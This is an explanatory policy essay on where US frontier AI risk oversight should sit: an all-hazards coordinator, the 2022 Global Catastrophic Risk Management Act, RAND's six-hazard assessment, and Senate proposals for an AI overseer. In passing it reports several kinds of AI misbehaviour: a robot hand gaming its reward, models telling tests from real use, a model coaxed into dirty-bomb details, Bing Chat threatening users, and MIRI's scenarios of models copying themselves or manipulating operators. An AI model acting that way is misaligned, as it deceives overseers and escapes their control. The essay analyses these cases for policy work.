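# Whether US frontier AI risk belongs under an all-hazards catastrophic-risk coordinator

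## What the choice is between

Many US federal agencies work on catastrophic risks. Health officials prepare for pandemics, the Department of Energy maintains the nuclear warheads, NASA tracks asteroids, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) plans for the aftermath of all kinds of disasters. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent addition to these risks, and the federal government has not settled where it belongs. One option is an all-hazards coordinator, a federal official or office that would direct work on all catastrophic risks, including AI, across agencies. Another is an AI-specific body, a federal office that would work only on AI. The two could also share the work.

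The question arises because AI can do damage by itself and can also worsen problems that other agencies handle. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim describe both. AI adds to existing dangers such as large-scale cyberattacks, the spread of biological and nuclear weapons, and military escalation in a crisis. AI systems that improve themselves might also escape human control, a possibility they attribute to "some analysts" rather than assert themselves. They consider present institutions poorly suited to AI risks, because many of these institutions cover one sector and the risks cut across several.

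In *Catalyzing Crisis*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security think tank, Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers argue that many catastrophic AI risks are variants of dangers the government already ranks high, such as nuclear escalation, biological attack and financial meltdown. That overlap doesn't settle who should manage these risks. If a terrorist designs a pathogen with the help of an AI model, the health department has a biodefense problem and the company behind the model has a problem with its safeguards.

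### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write code, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer, while a narrow system might only play chess or rank search results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term in much the same way. Because newer models keep surpassing older ones, any law or office that relies on the term needs a way to update its definition.

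Extreme AI risk is the chance that frontier AI causes or enables mass casualties, the failure of critical systems or a lasting loss of human control. It can arise through misuse, accident or loss of control. The term excludes other AI harms such as online fraud, fake intimate images and lost jobs.

Misuse means that a person sets out to do harm and a model helps. Uplift is how much the model improves that person's ability to do harm compared with other tools. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. That is weaker than finding that the models would help, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it is still hard to judge how far material obstacles hold such people back. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a later and firmer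 warning from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings. In an April 2026 statement, the experts warned that AI's growing skill at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires. The statement reflects a consensus of expert opinion and does not measure uplift.

In an accident nobody intends the harm. CNAS's examples are AI trading programs that cause a financial meltdown and AI-enabled command systems that start an exchange of weapons by mistake. Loss of control goes further, with an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse.

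A small case from 2026 illustrates the difference between an accident and loss of control. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), drawing on the New York Times, reports that AI agents (systems that act with little human supervision) from the developer Anthropic submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Assuming that nobody at the company wanted this, it was an accident, and a mild one, since people could still step in. Loss of control begins when they no longer can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but it drew on evidence published before December 2025, so it does not account for several incidents with AI systems in the summer of 2026.

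These distinctions affect who could be in charge. Misuse has a culprit whom police and intelligence agencies can pursue. An accident usually happens inside an organization that someone already oversees, such as a bank, a power company or a military command. Loss of control might leave no adversary to deter and no operator able to help.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 (the 2022 Act) defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale. The definition is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. Its examples are nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate shifts, giant volcanic eruptions, asteroid or comet collisions, and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. The last example covers AI, which the definition does not name. Existential risk refers to human extinction,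 while a catastrophic incident is a disaster that brings extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption to an area, even if the harm is not global.

Extreme AI risk and global catastrophic risk therefore only partly overlap. Suppose an AI-assisted attack blacked out a third of the United States for a month. That would be an extreme AI harm and a catastrophic incident, but it might not set back civilization at the global scale, so it could fall outside the remit of an official bound strictly by the statutory definition. CNAS instead defines catastrophes by states' capacity to respond. A catastrophe demands a state's highest level of response and at first exceeds what the state can manage, while an existential event threatens to overwhelm every state. The blackout would probably count as a catastrophe under the CNAS definition.

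The all-hazards approach means preparing for many kinds of disaster with one set of plans, staff and procedures. FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), a guide for state and local planners, gives the example of a flood, a wildfire and a release of hazardous materials. These differ in how fast they arrive and how much ground they cover, but any of them may require a town to evacuate people and open shelters. Planners can write the evacuation procedures once, in a base plan, and put whatever is specific to one hazard in an annex. Government Technology's *All-Hazards Doesn't Mean Plan for Everything* explains that planners use risk analysis to decide where to put their effort, because no jurisdiction has the resources to plan for every conceivable event.

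The shared work in FEMA's example, evacuation and shelter, happens after the water has risen or the chemical tank has leaked. Preventing a flood takes different expertise from preventing a leak. An all-hazards coordinator would extend the approach to assessment and prevention, where it is less obvious how much work the hazards have in common.

### Five jobs

Whether AI "belongs under" a general office depends on which piece of work is at issue. The debate often runs five of them together.

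Assessing risks means estimating how likely each catastrophe is, how bad it would be and how certain those estimates are. For this job, "belongs under" means that AI is included in a common study, with its own chapter alongside those on pandemics and nuclear war. The writers try to apply the same standards to each risk. The 2022 Act already requires a study of this kind.

Testing models is narrower and more hands-on. Testers measure what a particular model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs a water plant. They need access to the model, preferably before release, along with computing power and colleagues who know how such systems fail. The results need careful reading because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, performance in tests before release does not reliably predict risk afterwards, and it has become more common for models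 to distinguish tests from real use. For this work, "belongs under" refers to who employs the testers and who sees their findings first. The federal AI testing center, a small Commerce Department unit founded as the US AI Safety Institute, does the testing now. It can discover that a model is dangerous, but it cannot block the release by itself.

Binding rules require a regulator that can tell AI developers what to do and enforce it. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story in La Nación, uses car safety to show how a regulator differs from a testing body. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. The federal AI testing center only tests, and it began with companies that shared details of their models voluntarily. For rulemaking, then, where AI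 risk belongs depends on legal power, which a reorganization alone doesn't create. Congress would have to pass a law to create a federal overseer with binding powers, like the one Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King considered in April 2024 (the 2024 Senate framework).

Coordinating means getting agencies with their own budgets and powers to follow one plan, and settling who leads where their remits overlap. This can involve many parties. For the risk assessment alone, the U.S. Code lists, in sixteen numbered entries, the officials whose designees must take part, from the President's national security adviser to the heads of NASA and the National Science Foundation. Deciding where AI risk belongs therefore means deciding who convenes the agencies and who decides when they disagree. President Trump gave the AI part of this job to the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force he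 announced in October 2026.

For emergency response, whether AI risk "belongs under" the coordinator means whether the coordinator is in charge during an emergency. Some of the work would be familiar, since people without heat or water need shelter whether a storm or an AI system cut the supply. But shutting down a model that is running on thousands of machines takes a different skill, which a FEMA logistics officer would not be expected to have.

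The five jobs don't all have to go to one office. AI could be included in the common assessment while the testers stay in a separate office. The Federation of American Scientists briefing leans toward such a division, though it doesn't frame the question this way. It proposes that the federal AI testing center lead or own many of the tasks around model security, access controls and incident reporting. It also calls for crisis response and coordination across domains but doesn't name an office to handle them.

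### Three arrangements

The table sets the jobs against three simplified arrangements. Real proposals mix their features.

| Job | AI inside a general office | A separate AI body | A general coordinator working with an AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing risks | The office ranks AI beside other catastrophes | The body studies AI alone | The body estimates AI risk; the coordinator compares it with the rest |
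| Testing models | An AI team within the office | The body | The body |
| Making binding rules | The office, only if Congress grants the power | The body, only if Congress grants the power | The body or an existing regulator, within powers from Congress |
| Coordinating agencies | The office, for every risk | The body, for AI only | The coordinator across risks, with advice from the body |
| Responding to emergencies | The office directs, with FEMA and others | The body handles the AI system; FEMA and others handle the damage | The coordinator settles who leads; the body supplies technical help |

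The three arrangements hardly differ on rulemaking, because each depends on Congress to act. They differ most in assessment and coordination. A separate AI body has no duty to compare AI risk with pandemic risk, or to consider how moving money to AI affects pandemic planning. A general office has that duty, but it must also recruit and keep its own AI specialists. Under the third arrangement, the coordinator doesn't need those specialists, but someone has to manage the division of responsibilities between two offices.

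A coordinator can convene agencies, rank risks and report to the President or Congress. It usually cannot regulate companies, because its authority covers only other parts of government. Under the U.S. Code, the 2022 Act gives the Secretary of Homeland Security no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the required assessments and reports. If a coordinator of this type concluded that a forthcoming model was too dangerous to release, it could convene the relevant agencies and alert the President. To stop the release, it would have to find an agency with legal power over the developer or persuade the company not to proceed. Congress could give the coordinator that power, but the office would then be a regulator as well as a coordinator.

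The United States has no standing all-hazards coordinator. A Senate bill, *To establish an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk* (2022), came close to proposing one, but it would have created a committee rather than an official who directs the work. The law that passed that December instead required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, who both have large organizations to run, to coordinate an assessment.

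The all-hazards coordinator is therefore a proposal, while the federal AI testing center and the Super Intelligence Force already have staff, superiors and a record that outsiders can criticize. The coordinator has no record, and it is easy to assume it would have a budget and a standing among agencies that it might never get. The AI side is partly hypothetical too, since no federal body devoted solely to AI can yet set binding rules for developers.

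## Assessing AI alongside other catastrophes

Congress has already grouped AI with other catastrophes for assessment, the first of the five jobs. The record so far is one law and one completed study, which show how the government treats AI when it studies it alongside pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids.

### What the 2022 Act requires

The Act names two leaders for the assessment, but FEMA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, so in practice one department leads and the others send senior designees. The designee with the closest link to AI testing is probably the one representing the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, who oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where the Commerce Department founded the federal AI testing center. The Secretary must also consult experts on each kind of threat, including emerging technologies, and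 share what they say with the other agencies.

The first report was due by December 23, 2023, a year after the Act became law, and later ones are due every ten years. Under the U.S. Code, each report must estimate the total risk of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It must also include such estimates for the most concerning individual threats, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible", a qualification that later mattered a great deal for AI. The Secretary must also forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years, explain what makes it hard to assess, and recommend legislation.

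The Act also defines "global catastrophic and existential threats", more loosely than it defines global catastrophic risk. In the U.S. Code, these threats include anything that could lead to the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", even if the damage is not global. The month-long blackout of a third of the United States could therefore meet this definition, though it might not count as a global catastrophic risk. Each report must contain a comprehensive list of potential catastrophic or existential threats, even very unlikely ones, so the assessors can include AI harms well short of a worldwide collapse.

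The later sections require the Secretary to add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, which sets out how federal agencies work together in a disaster. The annex must explain how the government would meet basic needs such as food, water, shelter and communications after a catastrophe. Its writers must assume that much of the country's critical infrastructure is down, that state and local governments barely function, and that the military is fighting a war or otherwise unable to help much. FEMA then leads an exercise to test this strategy, and the Secretary reports the results to Congress.

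All of this concerns the aftermath of a collapse, so a planner could write the whole annex without knowing whether a virus, a war or an AI system had caused it. That makes the annex useful for many hazards, but it would not help prevent the release of a dangerous model.

The annex also has no deadline. The U.S. Code requires the exercise within a year of the annex and the follow-up report within a year of the exercise. If the department never adds the annex, neither of these deadlines takes effect.

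### The committee that Congress dropped

Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters proposed a stronger arrangement in June 2022 in the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (S. 4488). The bill would have required the President to establish an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk within 90 days. A senior representative of the President and a FEMA deputy administrator would have co-chaired it, and the President, rather than a cabinet secretary, would have had to submit the assessment to Congress.

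The bill would have required only one assessment, along with related reviews and planning. The President would have had to review whether intelligence collection and early-warning systems were good enough to judge particular threats. A second report would have examined whether the government could keep working through a global catastrophe. The strategy for meeting basic needs would have been due within a year, an implementation plan 90 days later, and a national exercise within a year of that plan.

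The version that a U.S. Senate committee approved on December 13, 2022 kept the interagency committee. It added the ten-year cycle and replaced the freestanding strategy with the annex, dropping the one-year deadline. Ten days later the Act became law as part of the annual defense authorization act, without the interagency committee, the review of early warning or the report on keeping the government working. By then the forecast period had shrunk from 30 years to ten.

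| | S. 4488 as introduced | The Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The President, with an interagency committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security, with the head of FEMA |
| Assessment | Once, within a year | Within a year, then every ten years |
| Strategy for basic needs | Due within a year | An annex to existing plans, with no deadline |
| Review of early warning | Required | Not required |
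| Director of National Intelligence | On the committee | Not on the list |

The last row has become more important since 2022. The Director of National Intelligence now leads the Super Intelligence Force and so coordinates AI policy at the White House, but has no guaranteed place in the assessment that is supposed to cover AI. The Secretary can invite the Director under a catch-all clause for other stakeholders.

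Under the bill, someone who speaks for the President would have chaired the committee. The Secretary of Homeland Security does not have that standing with the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of Energy. But a committee can stall as easily as a department can, so the loss is easy to overrate.

### RAND's assessment of six hazards

Homeland Security's science directorate and FEMA assigned the first assessment to a research center that RAND, a policy research organization, operates for the department. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It uses AI to represent the Act's "emerging technologies" and covers synthetic biology in the pandemic chapter. The Act doesn't require that choice, so a later Secretary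 could choose a different technology.

RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, dated October 31, 2024, announced the study about ten months after the first report to Congress was due. The study and that report are not necessarily the same document. RAND wrote the study to inform the government's response to the Act, with a note that the results don't necessarily reflect the department's official views.

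The team reviewed the literature, searching research databases for unclassified work on each of the six hazards. They asked the same questions about each: what causes the harm, how bad it could be, how good the evidence is, how the risk will change over the next decade, and what anyone could do about it. The consequences they considered were deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in society, and loss of human capabilities such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings. They reasoned that if they counted only deaths, they would miss a disaster that killed relatively few people but left governments unable to function.

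A literature review works better for assessing volcanic risk than AI risk, because it misses unpublished evidence. The geological evidence on eruptions is in journals, but much of the evidence on frontier AI comes from tests inside companies or from government testers who may not publish everything they find.

The table gives the main findings.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Trend over the next decade | Evidence |
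|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | City-sized devastation about every 100 years; global devastation about every 10 million years | Constant or decreasing | Geological record and astronomical observation |
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Constant | Clear that they occur; weaker on timing, place and global effects |
| Climate change | Warming above 4°C estimated at under 1% | Increasing | Good for the near term; weaker for later decades and tipping points |
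| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Increasing | Direct effects well understood; indirect effects less so |
| Pandemics | No single figure | Increasing | Strong for natural outbreaks; little for laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Increasing, with low confidence | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modeling |

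The entry on AI's trend leaves out a caveat in the study. Willis and colleagues label the risk "increasing" in their table of trends, but in the text they set AI apart from the other growing risks because the uncertainties make any change hard to judge with confidence. The two are compatible if one reads the label as a best guess, but a budget official who saw only the table would be more certain of the trend than Willis and colleagues were.

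*Global existential risks*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, praises the study and points out that it doesn't identify climate change as an existential risk. Assessing hazards in a common format encourages this kind of comparison.

The study was a first step under the Act for Homeland Security and FEMA, and was presented as the foundation for the remaining requirements, the annex and the exercise. The annex is the first thing to check when assessing the department's progress since 2024, because the exercise and the follow-up report depend on it.

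### How AI could lead to catastrophe

Willis and colleagues treat AI as a different kind of risk from the other five because, unlike an asteroid or a virus, it has no physical effect of its own. It does damage mainly by making other dangers worse, either when someone uses it to cause a catastrophe or when it influences an important system in ways people don't want.

The second route often begins with a specification failure, in which the goal that developers give a system doesn't fully capture what they intended. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball and rewarded it when a human observer thought it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to have grabbed it. The same kind of error in software that balances a power grid could go unnoticed until it caused a blackout.

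The chapter traces five pathways from AI to catastrophe.

The first leads to nuclear war. The authors think the least likely route is a badly designed AI system inside nuclear command and control setting off a weapon by itself. They think it much more likely that an AI system falsely reports an incoming attack and a leader who believes the report orders retaliation. A government might also trust AI so much that it risks a first strike, convinced that its sensors can find all of the enemy's weapons. Even AI outside nuclear systems could make war more likely, for example by helping one side locate the forces that the other relies on to deter an attack.

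AI could also help someone design a pathogen, but according to the paper, that person would still need equipment and skill, as well as information, to make it.

Environmental damage is the third pathway. A system that maximizes farm output might speed up deforestation if its objective didn't account for the value of forests. The authors regard this as an extension of what people already do. They consider AI about as likely as humans to cause a global environmental catastrophe, and they think that likelihood is high enough to be a concern.

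The fourth pathway is the disruption of economic, political and technical systems. In 2012 a fault in new trading software cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in one day. AI that made financial decisions at that speed could do more damage before anyone could reverse it. Attackers could also corrupt the data that an AI system learns from, so that it fails to notice an intrusion at a water plant. The authors judge that whether such a disruption became a global catastrophe would depend more on the weaknesses of the systems AI is attached to than on any revolutionary ability of the AI.

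The last pathway is human disempowerment, in which an AI system becomes so capable that people can no longer resist it. The chapter calls the likelihood of this over a century unknowable, finds "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years, and describes the scenarios as thought exercises. Overall, it judges the evidence inadequate to suggest that AI's effects on existing problems would produce a global catastrophe in the period studied.

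The weak point of this reasoning is how much it infers from an absence of evidence. The study warns elsewhere that low confidence in an outcome isn't the same as a low probability, and reading "no compelling evidence" as "won't happen" would confuse the two.

For each hazard, the assessment lists ways to prevent it, interrupt it, reduce its effects and recover from it. Under response and recovery, it marks AI "not applicable" because the possible pathways were too many and too poorly defined to plan for. But the Act's planning sections cover only response. The Act therefore includes AI in the assessment but requires no planning for the measures the assessment recommends for it, such as safer development, human oversight and the ability to roll back a faulty system.

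### The comparability argument

The best argument for assessing AI in a general office is that someone has to compare it with everything else. The version below is a reconstruction from the design of the Act, not a quotation from its supporters:

1. Budgets should follow relative risk, so the government should spend more on the larger dangers.
2. Officials can learn relative risk only from one common assessment.
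3. Only a general office will make such an assessment.

If all three hold, a general office should at least assess AI risk, but they don't determine who should test models or write rules.

The first premise is roughly right but leaves out how much risk the money can remove. The study found no credible way to prevent a supereruption, while astronomers can already find asteroids and engineers are experimenting with ways to deflect them. A dollar may therefore do more good against asteroids, even though they are the smaller risk. AI adds a further difficulty because, unlike a supervolcano, it has benefits. Willis and colleagues apply the idea of net risk, the risk that remains after accounting for benefits and precautions, to AI but consider it less relevant to volcanoes and asteroids. Budgets should therefore follow the risk that spending can remove without giving up too many benefits. The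 amended premise requires more comparison than the original, so it doesn't weaken the argument.

The second premise is the argument's weak point, as a comparison of asteroids and supereruptions shows. An asteroid large enough to cause global devastation strikes about once in 10 million years, so the chance of one during the Act's 30-year period is roughly 3 in a million. A supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years, which makes the chance 1 in 500 over the same period. The supereruption is therefore several hundred times as likely, although its global effects are less well understood.

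Astronomers and volcanologists worked separately, but their results can be compared because both count events per year. The premise that comparing hazards requires a common assessment is therefore too strong, since a shared unit is enough for hazards with a record of how often they occur.

AI has no such record, only surveys. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers, the median answer was a 5 percent chance that advanced AI's long-run effect on humanity would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. A similar survey in 2019 had a median of 2 percent. The 5 percent figure is more than ten thousand times the asteroid figure, but that ratio is no use to a budget office because the two figures measure different things. The asteroid figure is based on craters and telescope observations and covers 30 years, while the 5 percent is a median opinion with no end date.

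Willis and colleagues saw this problem and declined to compare the six hazards mainly by probability, writing that such a comparison "would submerge more information than it would reveal". So the one common assessment the government has commissioned under the Act doesn't provide the ranking that common assessment was supposed to offer. For AI, a common assessment doesn't produce a number that separate studies wouldn't have produced.

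Assessing AI alongside other catastrophes can still help in two ways. First, it can hold every hazard to the same standard of evidence. An office that studies only AI might present the 5 percent figure with little comment because it has no other figures for comparison. A team that has just worked through the asteroid data is more likely to notice how different the figures are. Second, such a team can tell officials that AI needs more research before it needs more response plans. The study similarly calls for federally funded research to reduce uncertainty, and for plans where the evidence is adequate.

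The other is to prevent double counting. Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI model to engineer a pandemic. An AI office would count this as AI risk and a health office as pandemic risk, and each could cite it when requesting money. If each office left it to the other, neither would count it. Because AI acts mainly through other hazards, much of its risk overlaps with theirs, and someone has to decide where to count it. On this point, the second premise holds up better for AI than for asteroids, whose risk rarely overlaps with another department's.

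The third premise, that only a general office will make such an assessment, is false as stated, because two officials with other jobs commissioned the RAND study from a contractor even though no general office exists. It is more plausible that without a general office, nobody will use the assessment. Under the Act, each report goes to the Senate committees for homeland security and armed services and the House committees for transportation and armed services, but not to the appropriations committees, which write the spending bills. This is a strange omission if the purpose is to make budgets follow risk. Nobody in the executive branch is responsible for turning the findings into a budget either.

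An all-hazards coordinator could fill that gap, but so could an existing office. The White House budget office already compares requests from every department, and Congress could require it to take the assessment into account. The comparability argument supports giving a common assessment to an office that controls funding. It supports an all-hazards coordinator only if no existing office would take on that role.

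### A ten-year cycle

Ten years between assessments is reasonable for asteroids and volcanoes but looks far too long for AI. The rate of supereruptions won't change between 2023 and 2033, and an update each decade will mostly cover improvements in detection.

METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. That is at least a 270-fold increase in a little over three years, while the Act's second report isn't due until December 2033.

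METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the later figure is only a lower bound. Task length also measures ability rather than danger, since a model that can do two days' work on software cannot necessarily cause a blackout. But the RAND study cited GPT-4 as an example of the large language models of its day, and it said that AI would be harder to understand and control as it improved. Its finding of no compelling evidence for disempowerment within 30 years may still hold, though the technology has since changed a great deal and the Act does not require anyone to review it again for years.

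Congress can shorten the ten-year cycle by changing a single phrase in the Act, and the Act already allows the Secretary to order an update sooner. It also requires each report to propose better ways of assessing these risks on an ongoing basis. The House has shown some interest in more frequent assessments by passing H.R. 1736, which would require Homeland Security to regularly assess how terrorists could use generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

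The reply is a sound objection to the ten-year interval, but H.R. 1736 covers only one technology and one kind of misuse, so it would leave out accidents and loss of control. Its assessments would also have no chapters on pandemics or nuclear war to compare AI with. A full study of six hazards every year would keep the comparison, but most of the effort would go into rewriting chapters on hazards that had barely changed, such as volcanoes and asteroids.

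A better schedule would revise the estimates for some hazards more often than others. People who work on AI full time could revise the AI estimates every few months, and a general assessor could compare the latest ones with estimates for other hazards every two or three years, or sooner after a major change. This would require two groups with different skills, and the AI group would need enough access to models to know when its last estimate is out of date.

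## Proposals for a dedicated frontier AI overseer

Revising estimates of AI risk every few months requires access to the models, and US developers still decide how much access to give the government. Since 2024, members of Congress have proposed several overseers with a legal right to that access. The first proposal left open who the overseer should be, and later bills have chosen three different departments.

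### The 2024 Senate framework

On April 16, 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent a letter to the four senators who led the chamber's work on AI. It included a two-page plan, the 2024 Senate framework (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024). The senators focused on four "extreme risks": the development of biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons with the help of AI. They acknowledged worries about fraud, bias, privacy and jobs but left them to other proposals.

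Most of their evidence consists of warnings from officials and experts. They concede that a dedicated person, especially one with training, could already find much of the relevant information online. They worry about a single tool that gathers it and answers simple questions from people without training. In one experiment they cite, Matt Korda got a language model to explain how to build a dirty bomb, an ordinary explosive packed with radioactive material. The model first repeated widely available information, then gave more precise estimates in response to further questions. This is weak evidence of uplift, because a plausible explanation may not help anyone build the device.

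The senators also cited testimony from a September 2023 hearing that the government might lack the legal authority to respond to dangerous general-purpose models. The framework focuses more on filling that gap than on establishing how large the danger is.

The framework covers a model only if its training takes more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it is either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took the 10^26 threshold from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and expected the government to revisit the threshold regularly. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the Office of Senator Jack Reed describes the covered models as "yet to be developed", so in April 2024 the rules would have applied only to future models.

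The first duties would fall on companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI. They would have to report big purchases or heavy use to the overseer and know who their customers are, especially foreign ones.

A company would notify the overseer before it started training a frontier model. During development, it would have to build in safeguards against the four risks and meet cybersecurity standards to prevent theft or leaks of the model. The overseer might also require reports on both.

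Before releasing a model, the developer would need to have it evaluated and get a license. Licenses would be tiered, so a developer could release a low-risk model as open source but might have to limit a riskier one to vetted customers. The evaluation would consider only the safeguards against the four risks, so the overseer could not refuse a license because a model was biased or likely to put people out of work.

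On who the overseer should be, the senators listed four options:

- **A new interagency coordinating body.** They suggested the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) as a model. Its members come from several departments and review foreign investments in American companies for national-security risks, and the President can block a deal.
- **The Department of Commerce.** It could use NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology.
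- **The Department of Energy.** It has supercomputers, oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with classified information.
- **A new agency.** The senators' reason was that frontier models pose new risks that don't fit neatly into any existing agency's remit.

The framework therefore left open whether AI should have its own body or share one with other risks. Choosing the Energy Department, which already looks after nuclear warheads, would put AI alongside another catastrophic risk, while a new agency would keep it separate. The interagency body seems closest to an all-hazards coordinator, but it would cover only frontier AI. None of the four options is an office for all catastrophic risks.

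Under every option, the overseer's staff would include both AI scientists and engineers and specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security. Other agencies could lend these specialists. So even a new agency would depend on people who normally work on other hazards.

### An office in the Commerce Department

Eight months later, the senators chose the Department of Commerce to house the overseer. With Senator Maggie Hassan, they introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on December 19, 2024, which would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. An Under Secretary with national-security experience, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would have run the office.

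The bill names eight departments and agencies that the office would have had to work with, including Energy, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services and the National Security Agency (NSA). Each would have lent the office at least one employee for at least a year. The office would also have led the other agencies' work under the bill, making it a coordinator as well as a regulator, though only for AI.

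The bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and the condition about a model's purpose, and added a condition that people in the United States be able to use the model. The Secretary of Commerce would have recommended to Congress any changes at least every two years. Owners of the largest data centers would have had to report the centers' locations. The cutoff was a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A data center running at that theoretical maximum would reach the model threshold in about 12 days.

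The addition of radiological weapons brought the list of risks to five. To assess these risks, the Under Secretary would first have set a baseline for how able a person is to create such a threat without a covered model. The evaluation would then have tested for an increase over that baseline, which is the same concept as uplift.

The review would have worked as follows:

1. The office designs the evaluation, and the developer runs it. The Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, calls this a "take-home test".
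2. The developer sends in the results and gives written notice that it wants to release the model.
3. The Under Secretary may open a review, which can last up to 90 days, and may ask for more material.
4. If the developer has not done enough to reduce the five risks, the Under Secretary may prohibit the release but must explain why.
5. The developer can ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each has a 90-day limit.

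This is weaker than the license in the framework, because a licensing system bars a developer from releasing a model until the overseer agrees. Under the bill, the office would have had to act to stop a release, and it could have chosen not to review a model at all. This design comes close to the "presumption of approval" that Hassan's office promises, although the phrase doesn't appear in the bill. The bill also doesn't expressly ban releasing a model during a review, though it lets the Secretary set timelines by regulation, which a careful Secretary would have done early.

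Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. Other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. A company that spends several billion dollars a year on AI might be able to afford that, so the threat of prison would probably have deterred its executives more.

The bill authorized $50 million for the office, which looks modest given that it would have had to write regulations, design tests in five fields and defend its decisions against some of the richest companies in the country. The bill also let the Under Secretary hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil-service rules on appointment, pay and dismissal, presumably because the office would have had to compete with AI companies for staff.

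Congress never created the office. *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, a bill tracker from the American Institute of Physics, lists only one action, the bill's introduction in December 2024. That Congress ended about two weeks later, and *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the bill as defunct. Congress had no time to consider the bill, so its failure is weak evidence of how much support the office would have had. Romney hoped the bill would start a discussion.

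### The missing risk

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, sent comments on the framework to Romney's office on May 17, 2024, the senators' deadline. MIRI believes that smarter-than-human AI could well threaten human existence unless people handle it with extreme care, which is a stronger view of the danger than the senators took. It called the framework an excellent first step but pointed out that all four risks involve people misusing a model. The framework had no provision for a model that does harm although its user means well.

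MIRI calls this "risk from model autonomy". A model might launch a cyberattack to gain computing resources, copy itself to another machine or manipulate the people who operate it. MIRI argues that loss of control becomes more likely if nobody watches for such behavior. Its example of unintended behavior is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened users in 2023. Microsoft had not foreseen this, but the harm was minor. The case is evidence that developers can misjudge how a model will behave, not that a model could escape from them.

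Adding the risk of a model acting on its own would change when the overseer tests. Testing before release may be early enough for a model that helps terrorists, because it is mainly dangerous once they can use it. But a model that acts on its own could do damage during training or while employees use it inside the company. MIRI therefore wanted tests during development as well as before release, and cybersecurity standards that would keep a model from escaping as well as from being stolen.

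The overseer would have to test for autonomy differently than for misuse. In a misuse test, experts pick the most dangerous actions, and testers check whether a person with the model can carry them out. In an autonomy test, testers must discover everything the model can do, and MIRI concedes that the science for this is missing. MIRI also wanted outsiders to do some of the testing, because AI companies should not be "grading their own homework".

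The December bill adopted almost none of this. The developer would still have run its own evaluation, and the Under Secretary could not have required it to test for anything beyond the five listed risks. The office would have studied new and unforeseen risks and reported to Congress every two years, with the first report due within three years. Its staff could have written about evidence that a model was evading human control, but could not have blocked the model on that ground.

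The senators' choice is defensible, since a short list of familiar weapons is easier to agree on and a regulator that stops a product because of an unreliable test may lose in court. But MIRI's own concession supports more research and cautious rules, whereas the bill barred the office from requiring such tests even if they improved.

By leaving out loss of control, the framework also left out the risk that best justifies a body devoted to AI. Each of the senators' four risks already has officials who know it well. Health officials understand pathogens, the Energy Department understands nuclear weapons, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency understands attacks on computer networks. A general coordinator could bring these officials together, but no department has comparable experience with an AI system that resists its operators.

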